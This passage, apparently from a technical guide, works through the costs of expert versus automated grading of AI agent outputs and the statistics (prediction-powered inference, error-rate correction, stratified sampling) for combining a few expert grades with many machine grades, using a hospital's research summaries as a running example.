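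Recruitment and training add further costs. OpenAI required candidates to have at least four years' experience, then put them through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Experts also reviewed each of the benchmark's 1,320 tasks five times on average.

For the hospital, the main costs in expert time would be:

| Work | When it arises | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Write a general rubric | Once | 4 hours |
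| Grade an ordinary batch | Every two weeks | 35 hours |
| Have a new rater grade the 12 anchors | When a rater joins | 6 hours, plus training |
| Regrade 170 older summaries | When the rubric changes | 85 hours |
| Read the 10 summaries whose automated scores changed most | When the automated grader changes | 5 hours |

Detecting a 10-point change in the pass rate requires regrading 170 summaries, which takes as much time as almost five weeks of ordinary work. The hospital therefore has good reason to collect small rubric changes and adopt them together. A serious gap in the rubric shouldn't wait, because graders will miss the same fault in every batch until it is fixed.

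### What automated grading saves

The largest reported savings come from short texts. At the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with human graders:

| Work graded | One person | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 47 student essays | 5 hours, $300 | 10 seconds, $0.19 |
| 48 answers to biology questions | 4 hours, $240 | 16 seconds, $0.16 |

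The model was about 1,500 times cheaper on both tasks. However, the human figures come from a small pilot in which three administrative assistants graded the essays and three research assistants graded the biology answers. None were experts in the material they graded. The graders' rate of $60 an hour also includes the institute's overhead. At the $16 an hour that Dev and colleagues estimate for a crowdwork platform, the model would be about 400 times cheaper. They report a ratio of 726 for the essays, but their prices of $79.90 and $0.19 give 420.

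The comparison also assumes that experts have already graded the same texts. A hospital needs those grades to check whether the cheap scores are accurate, so if it has none, it has to pay for them before it can rely on the 19-cent alternative.

Automated grading saves proportionally less on long research outputs. *PaperBench* (2025) describes a benchmark in which agents try to replicate AI research papers. Its automated grader judges each rubric requirement in a separate call, which includes the paper, the full rubric and the ten most relevant files from the agent's submission. With OpenAI's o3-mini, grading one submission cost about $66, or $10 in a lighter version that covers only the code. Experts reportedly need dozens of hours per paper. At 24 hours and $47 an hour, a person would cost $1,128, about 17 times the $66 for o3-mini.

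Much of the $66 pays for sending the same material again with each requirement. Dev and colleagues found that a single call with one rubric usually did at least as well as more elaborate methods. They didn't test this on long research reports, but a team can check whether the extra calls improve its grades before paying for them on every report.

When automated grading is cheap, expert review makes up most of the cost. Suppose the hospital's automated grader scores 400 summaries a month at 10 cents each, or $40 in total. If experts also grade 40 of them, they need 20 hours, which costs $940 at $47 an hour. Halving the model's price would save $20, while a smaller expert sample could save hundreds of dollars, though how small it can safely be is a statistical question.

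### When a person checks every output

A sample can show how good the agent's summaries are on average, but it won't stop one bad summary from reaching a manager. For that, somebody has to check each summary before it is used. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the cost of having an expert review a model's output and redo the work if it isn't good enough:

expected cost = model cost + review cost + (1 − *w*) × cost of doing the work by hand.

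Here *w* is the chance that the reviewer accepts the output. Patwardhan and colleagues set it to the share of outputs that graders preferred to a professional's work, which is a demanding standard. Doing a task by hand cost $361 on average, and reviewing an output cost $86. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its output for less than a dollar, but *w* was only 39%. The expected cost was therefore about $87 + 0.61 × $361 = $307. This was only 15% less than doing the task by hand, even though the model's output was 474 times cheaper than a professional's, because a person had to review the output and often redo the task.

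Review saves money if *w* × $361 exceeds $87, so *w* must be above about 24%. For the older GPT-4o, *w* was only 12.5%, so trying it first cost more than doing the work by hand.

Reviewers would probably accept more of current models' work, but the cost of review still limits the saving. Even if they accepted everything, a task would cost $87 instead of $361. Beyond that point, a better agent can reduce the cost only by making review quicker, for example by showing the passage that supports each claim. The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which favours the model, and the review that a colleague's work would normally receive, which favours the professional.

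For some agents, human review of every output is unrealistic. The interview agent in Zhang and Esposito's study conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. At $13 per review, checking them all would cost more than $400,000 a week.

### When qualified reviewers are scarce

Projects can't always find another qualified reader by offering more money. Hwang and colleagues had five experts do the preference rankings. Split equally, the work would have taken each of them more than 60 hours, and one of the five was a mathematician judging computer science.

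Suppose only one surgeon can judge the hospital's summaries on hip implants, and has two hours a month for it. At half an hour each, the surgeon can grade four. If other raters handle citations and clarity, and the surgeon needs only ten minutes per summary to look for omissions and unfair weighting, the surgeon can review 12 in the same two hours. An anchor then takes a twelfth of the surgeon's monthly time instead of a quarter.

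Those two hours may cost more than the surgeon's salary for them, because the surgeon could otherwise spend them with patients. To get a second specialist grade on the summaries with the most important consequences, the hospital could send a few a year to a surgeon elsewhere.

Busy reviewers also take longer to respond. In Zhang and Esposito's data, about half the scores in a batch arrived roughly a week after the interviews, and the agent may have changed by then.

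### How often to grade

Frequent grading is expensive, while infrequent grading leaves the team relying on old results. Zhang and Esposito derive an interval that balances the two costs. In simplified form,

average weekly cost = *c* / *h* + *L* × *q* × *h* / 2.

*h* is the number of weeks between batches and *c* is the cost of a batch. The drift rate *q* is the variance that unpredictable changes in the agent's quality add each week. If the team's estimate of quality is wrong by *e* points, acting on it costs *L* × *e*² a week, where *L* is the loss weight. The variance from drift grows steadily from zero just after one batch to *q* × *h* just before the next, so its average is *q* × *h* / 2.

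A longer interval lowers the first cost and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

*h* = √(2*c* / (*L* × *q*)).

Suppose the quality of the hospital's summaries typically changes by 0.1 points a week, so *q* is 0.01. Let *L* be $60,000, so an error of 0.2 points costs $2,400 a week. Then *L* × *q* is $600 per week squared. If a batch costs $3,000, the best interval is √(2 × 3,000 / 600), or about 3.2 weeks. If a batch costs four times as much, the interval doubles to 6.3 weeks.

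| Weeks between batches | Grading, per week | Loss from outdated results, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | $300 | $3,300 |
| 2 | $1,500 | $600 | $2,100 |
| 3.2 | $950 | $950 | $1,900 |
| 5 | $600 | $1,500 | $2,100 |
| 12 | $250 | $3,600 | $3,850 |

Any interval from two to five weeks keeps the total cost within about 11% of the minimum. This helps because few teams know their loss weight. If the hospital's estimate of *L* × *q* is wrong by a factor of four, its interval is wrong by a factor of two, and the total cost is 25% above the minimum.

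Only recurring costs belong in *c*, so money already spent on a rubric doesn't affect the interval. The loss weight grows with the number of summaries people use, so if that number quadruples, the interval should halve.

The formula assumes, among other things, that losses grow with the square of the error at a constant rate. This suits an agent whose mistakes are frequent and cause moderate losses, but not one for which a single terrible summary matters more than anything else.

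The formula also assumes that quality drifts in small, random steps. Apart from changes at its releases and the late-May jump, the interview agent's estimated drift was zero, so under the formula it would never be graded again. A team should grade an agent like this after every known change, and also on a regular schedule to catch unknown changes.

Another assumption is that the noise in each batch's average is small compared with the drift between batches. If the $3,000 buys 100 gradings, each with a noise standard deviation of 1.5 points, the variance of their average is 0.0225. Drift adds only 0.032 in 3.2 weeks, so the noise isn't negligible. Zhang and Esposito's full formula, which includes the noise, gives an interval of about 2.8 weeks in this case.

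The formula also assumes results are available immediately. In the same example, a one-week delay adds *L* × *q* × 1, or $600 a week, no matter how often the hospital grades. Getting grades back a week sooner would therefore be worth up to about $1,900 per batch.

Zhang and Esposito don't calculate the best interval for the interview agent because they didn't know the full cost of a batch or the loss weight. Their five-week figure for how long a result stays current doesn't take cost into account. But the formula also gives the loss that would justify a given interval. Rater pay came to about $3,600 every two weeks. For a two-week interval to be best at that price, *L* × *q* must be $1,800. With their estimate of drift, misjudging the agent by 0.2 standard deviations would have to cost the firm about $9,700 a week, or 11 to 30 cents per interview. A manager can probably judge whether that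 loss is plausible more easily than estimate the loss weight directly.

### When nobody can act on the grades

The formula assumes that the team can repair the faults it finds. Zhang and Esposito prove that if the team can't repair anything, or has fixed its repairs in advance, grading has no value, however often it is done. The repairs and failures would be the same without the grades, so the programme's net value is minus its cost.

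Their example with two possible faults shows how the value depends on repair capacity. One of the faults causes a loss of 10, but nobody knows which, and each repair costs 1:

| Repairs the team can make | Expected gain without grades | Gain with grades | Value of the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Grades are most valuable to a team that can fix some faults but has to choose among them. If a team can repair only one of two faults, grades save it from guessing which one matters. If it can repair both, grades save it only the unnecessary repair.

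The interview firm received new findings about every two weeks but changed its live agent's behaviour only three times in five months. Zhang and Esposito think this suggests the firm lacked the capacity to fix problems more than it lacked information, though bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. If they are right, the firm might gain more from more engineering time than from more ratings.

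They also estimate how much the rating programme would have to reduce support tickets to cover its raters' pay. In September 2026, candidates filed 428 fewer interview-related tickets than they would have at May's ratio of interview-related to technical tickets. If handling one ticket costs $100, the programme would need to have caused 18% of that reduction. At $25 a ticket, it would need to have caused 73%. The result depends heavily on the months compared, since the average reduction from June to September was much smaller. The calculation also leaves out the engineers' time.

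A hospital that buys its agent from a supplier may be unable to repair it, but it can respond to poor grades in other ways. It can stop using the agent for certain questions, have a specialist read its summaries on them, or change suppliers. The team should decide before each batch which results would lead to which actions. If no result would change anything, it can skip the batch. Zhang and Esposito also recommend recording which finding prompted each change, which the interview firm's change log doesn't include. A line in a spreadsheet would be enough for the hospital.

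## Statistical theory: how far a few expert grades can correct many automated ones

Suppose the hospital's automated grader passes 72% of 1,000 summaries. Its grades cost little, but it may be too lenient. Experts have time to grade only about 100 summaries, too few for a precise estimate on their own. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two sets of grades. The method uses the expert grades to estimate the automated grader's average error, then removes that error from the automated average. It makes no assumptions about how good the automated grader is, though a better one gives a more precise result.

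### Correcting the automated average

The experts and the machine both grade another 100 summaries, which the team draws at random from the same period:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine passes | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Machine fails | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

The machine's pass rate on these summaries is 9 points higher than the experts', so the team subtracts 9 points from its rate on the 1,000:

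corrected rate = 72% + (61% − 70%) = 63%.

The standard error combines two variances. The machine's pass rate on the 1,000 summaries has a variance of 0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000, or about 0.0002. The correction is the average difference between the expert and machine grades on 100 summaries. The difference is −1 for the 14 summaries that only the machine passes, +1 for the 5 that only the experts pass, and 0 for the rest. These differences have a mean of −0.09 and a mean square of 0.19, so their variance is 0.19 − 0.09² = 0.182, and the variance of their average is 0.182 / 100, or about 0.0018. The two variances add up to about 0.0020, and the standard error is the square root, about 0.045 or 4.5 percentage points.

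The 100 expert grades alone have a variance of 0.61 × 0.39 / 100 = 0.0024, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points. Reducing the standard error to 4.5 points with expert grades alone would take about 118 of them, so the 1,000 machine grades improve precision about as much as 18 more expert grades would. More machine grades would hardly help, because 90% of the remaining variance comes from the 100 shared summaries. With 10,000 machine grades, the standard error would still be 4.3 points.

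The uncorrected machine average looks far more precise, with a standard error of 1.4 points, but its 95% interval of 69% to 75% excludes the corrected estimate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running significance tests on such raw scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when people and the machine agreed almost perfectly. This is probably because a consistent grader produces little noise, so even a small bias looks like a real difference.

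### Giving the machine less weight

Subtracting the machine's full error also brings in some of its noise. The team can instead start from the experts' rate and use only part of the machine's information:

corrected rate = experts' rate + *w* × (machine's rate on the 1,000 − machine's rate on the 100).

With *w* = 1, this is the same as before, and with *w* = 0 it ignores the machine. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts vary together. Their covariance is the share of summaries that both pass minus the product of the two pass rates, or 0.56 − 0.61 × 0.70 = 0.133. The variance of a machine verdict is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. With 100 shared summaries and 1,000 others, the best weight is

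*w* = 0.133 / (0.21 × (1 + 100 / 1,000)) = 0.58.

The estimate becomes 61% + 0.58 × 2 points, or 62.2%, and its standard error falls to 4.0 points. This is as precise as an estimate from 147 expert grades alone. The extra 47 grades would have taken the experts about 24 hours at half an hour each.

The team has to estimate the weight from the same 100 summaries, and this estimate becomes unreliable when there are very few summaries. Arawjo's software adjusts the weight for this uncertainty and gives no result with fewer than 15 human grades.

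*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied the method to a public set of shopping searches to estimate how many of the top four results were relevant. With 30 human-graded searches, the standard error was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's grades for 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50, about as much as 18 more human-graded searches would have. The machine grades cost $946, but grades for only 3,000 searches would have given nearly the same standard error. That is 100 machine grades per human grade, which by the formula achieves 99% of the possible reduction in variance, while ten per human grade achieves 91%.

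### Why the saving stops at half

With unlimited machine grades, tuned correction multiplies the value of each expert grade by

1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the expert and machine verdicts. For the hospital, *ρ*² is 0.35 and the limit is 1.55, so no number of machine grades can be worth more than 55 expert grades. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that *ρ*² should be at least 0.4 for the machine to be worthwhile, and that a machine below 0.2 is too poor to use.

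Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples of pass-or-fail grades. Their main theorem then gives a limit for graders that are no better than the system they grade. It has two conditions:

- The grader agrees with the experts on at least half of the outputs.
- It agrees with them no more often than the agent passes. If the agent passes 90% of the time, for example, agreement is at most 90%.

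Under these conditions, *ρ*² is at most 0.5, so correction can at most halve the number of expert grades needed. On tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, the second condition represents a grader that is no better than the agent, because the agreement rate measures the grader's skill and the pass rate measures the agent's.

Dorner and colleagues prove the theorem with calculus, but pass-or-fail grades allow a shorter argument. If the agent's pass rate is *b*, always guessing that the experts will pass a summary is right with probability *b*. A grader that meets the second condition is right no more often than that, so its verdict cannot improve on this guess, and the best guess is still wrong with probability 1 − *b*.

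Now take all the summaries that received the same machine verdict, and let *x* be the share of them that the experts pass. The best guess for this group is wrong with a probability equal to the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*. The experts' verdicts within the group have a variance of *x*(1 − *x*). Because the larger of *x* and 1 − *x* is at least one half, this variance is at least half the probability of a wrong guess. Averaged over both machine verdicts, the variance that the machine leaves unexplained is therefore at least (1 − *b*) / 2. The experts' verdicts have a total variance of *b*(1 − *b*), so

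unexplained share ≥ ((1 − *b*) / 2) / (*b*(1 − *b*)) = 1 / (2*b*) ≥ 1/2.

If at least half of the variance remains, the automated grader can at most double the effective size of the expert sample. At a pass rate of 80%, the limit is lower, at 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no grades, the gain stayed below a factor of two, and often well below, except when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They report that earlier studies of such corrections rarely found gains above 50%.

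### When a better grader escapes the limit

The limit rises if the grader makes fewer mistakes than the agent. If its error rate is *ε* times the agent's failure rate, with *ε* below 1, the limit is 2 / *ε*. A grader that errs half as often as the agent fails could in principle make each expert grade worth four.

The hospital's grader is already better than the agent, because it disagrees with the experts on 19% of summaries while the agent fails 39%. Under the theorem, the gain could be as large as a factor of about 4.1, but the actual limit is 1.55. A grader that is better than the agent therefore makes a large gain possible but doesn't guarantee one.

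As the agent improves, the same grader becomes less useful. Suppose the agent passes 95% of the time, and the grader catches half of the failures and wrongly fails 3% of the good summaries. The grader agrees with the experts on almost 95% of summaries, up from 81% in the earlier example, but its largest possible gain falls from 55% to 26%. Most of this agreement would be expected by chance, and chance agreement contributes nothing to the correction.

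A grader is most likely to escape the limit when checking is easier than writing. For example, comparing a figure with its source is much easier than finding the source. Expert guidance on what a report must contain, as in *DEER*, could also help by giving the grader knowledge that the agent lacks. The grader is less likely to escape the limit when judging whether a summary has overlooked an important trial, because it may need to be as good at searching as the agent.

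The theorem therefore limits savings most where research is hardest to grade. If the hospital wants a 95% margin of error of 5 points, experts working alone would have to grade about 366 summaries. With unlimited grades from the machine in the first example, they would still have to grade about 236.

Each agent also needs its own expert sample, because the automated grader's bias can differ between agents. In an extreme example from Dorner and colleagues, a model grades better models using its own answers to yes-or-no questions as the answer key. If the better models are right wherever the grader is, they disagree with it only where it is wrong. The best model then gets the lowest score, and the whole ranking is reversed. The difference between two agents' separate tuned estimates, each like the hospital's, has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so the hospital could detect only gaps above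 roughly 11 points.

### Estimating false passes and false fails

A rival method estimates how often the machine makes each kind of mistake. In the hospital's table, it passes 14 of the 39 summaries that the experts fail, a false-pass rate of 36%. It fails 5 of the 61 that they pass, a false-fail rate of 8%. If the true pass rate is *θ*, the machine should pass 92% of the good summaries and 36% of the bad ones:

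0.72 = 0.918 × *θ* + 0.359 × (1 − *θ*).

Solving this gives *θ* = (0.72 − 0.359) / (0.918 − 0.359), or 64.6%. Epidemiologists use the same calculation, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two approaches and prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples. By their formulas, the hospital's results are:

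| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error | Equivalent expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 61% | 4.9 points | 100 |
| Full correction | 63% | 4.5 points | 118 |
| Tuned correction | 62.2% | 4.0 points | 147 |
| Error-rate correction | 64.6% | 7.0 points | 49 |

Error-rate correction does worse here than using the expert grades alone. It uses those grades only to estimate the error rates and ignores their direct evidence that 61% of summaries pass. It also divides by the difference between 0.918 and 0.359, which multiplies any error by 1.8. Fitting the pass rate and both error rates to all the data at once makes use of that direct evidence and, in large samples, is as precise as tuned correction.

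In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict each error rate in this joint fit to a plausible range calculated from the expert sample. For the hospital's false-pass rate, that range would be about 28% to 45%. The restriction can introduce some bias but reduces the variance. They report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all outputs alike, with the largest gains when expert grades are few.

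Error rates also show how a grader goes wrong. A false-pass rate of 36% means that the hospital's grader misses more than a third of bad summaries, which the 9-point correction doesn't show. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the grader's error rates to test whether an agent's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They accept less statistical power than prediction-powered inference would give in return for knowing these rates.

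Suppose the hospital wants evidence that fewer than half of its summaries are bad. If exactly half were bad, the machine would fail about 36% of all summaries. After allowing for chance and for uncertainty in the error rates, the test requires a machine fail rate below 28.8%. The actual rate is 28%, so the agent barely passes. It passes more easily on the experts' grades alone, with a fail rate of 39% against a cut-off of about 42%.

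Much of the uncertainty comes from estimating the grader's error rates. If the hospital knew them exactly, the standard error of its pass rate would fall from 7.0 to 2.5 points, about what 370 expert grades would give. The hospital could take the rates from a large earlier study, but they apply only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the hospital's agent and topics.

### Choosing what the experts read

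Experts can learn more per hour by reading summaries that the automated grader is likely to get wrong. Shen and colleagues group outputs by the grader's confidence and can assign more expert grades to the uncertain groups. When they did, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the strongest alternative they tested, a reduction that would otherwise take about 43% more expert grades.

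For example, suppose the machine is unsure about 200 of 1,000 summaries and wrongly passes half of them. It is confident about the other 800 and wrongly passes 5%. Its average error is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14 points. If the experts have time to grade 100 summaries, they should grade about 36 from the unsure group and 64 from the other. The team then calculates the error in each group and weights it by the group's share of all summaries. This gives an estimate of the machine's error with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 for a simple random sample of 100. A simple random sample would need 160 summaries to be as precise.

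Without the weights, the 100 grades would suggest an error of 21 points instead of 14, and the agent would look 7 points worse than it is. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami et al., 2023) shows that estimates remain valid if the researchers control each document's chance of going to an expert. The team can therefore send doubtful summaries to experts more often, if it sets those chances in advance and corrects for them.

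Every group of summaries should have some chance of being read by an expert. If the experts read only the summaries the grader was unsure about, they would never see the 40 that it confidently but wrongly passed, which may include the one with the missing trial that neither the agent nor the grader knows about. Summaries that managers complain about are worth reading too, but adding them to the random sample would inflate the estimated failure rate.

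The factor-of-two limit still applies within any group that meets its conditions, however carefully the summaries are chosen. When Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU into its 57 subjects and had Claude grade the weaker GPT-4, the possible gain exceeded a factor of two in only six subjects.

### If the panel or the agent changes

All these methods assume that the expert sample is drawn at random, with equal or known chances of selection, from the same outputs as the machine's grades. The hospital can partly check this by comparing the machine's pass rates on the two samples. The difference between 70% and 72% in the example could be due to chance, but 85% and 72% would suggest that the experts had received easier summaries.

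The methods also treat the experts' verdicts as the truth, even where more than one verdict is reasonable. A fault that both the experts and the automated grader miss adds nothing to the difference between their grades, so the correction doesn't account for it. If the experts' standard changes, so does the corrected rate.

Suppose the hospital's experts score summaries out of 10, pass those above a fixed mark, and become half a point stricter. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1.2 points and each grading adds noise of 1.6, as in earlier examples, the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. For bell-shaped scores, the stricter standard reduces the experts' pass rate from 61% to about 51%. The machine's rates stay the same, and the corrected rate becomes

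72% + (51% − 70%) = 53%.

The agent seems to have become 10 points worse, although it has not changed. The standard error is still about 4.5 points because it covers only chance in the choice of summaries. The team might notice that the gap between the experts' grades and the machine's has grown from 9 to 19 points, but the gap could also have grown because the agent started making mistakes that the machine is worse at spotting. Regrading anchors would help to tell the two explanations apart.

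Expert grades correct the machine's grades less reliably if the agent has changed since the experts graded its work. The hospital's panel grades 40 new summaries a fortnight, so it needs five weeks to grade 100, and the agent may change in that time. Suppose the supplier releases a new version and the machine's pass rate rises from 72% to 80%. The corrected pass rate is 71% if the hospital subtracts the old 9-point correction, but (0.80 − 0.359) / 0.559, or 79%, if it uses the old error rates.

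Which figure is closer depends on what the supplier changed. If the new version only adds citations that raise the machine's grades, the true rate is still about 63% and both figures are too high. If it writes more good summaries, and the machine misgrades good and bad ones at the same rates as before, 79% is about right and 71% is too low. The hospital can't tell these cases apart using the old expert grades, so it needs experts to grade a new random sample from the new version. Divekar also warns about changes over time between the human-graded and machine-graded samples.
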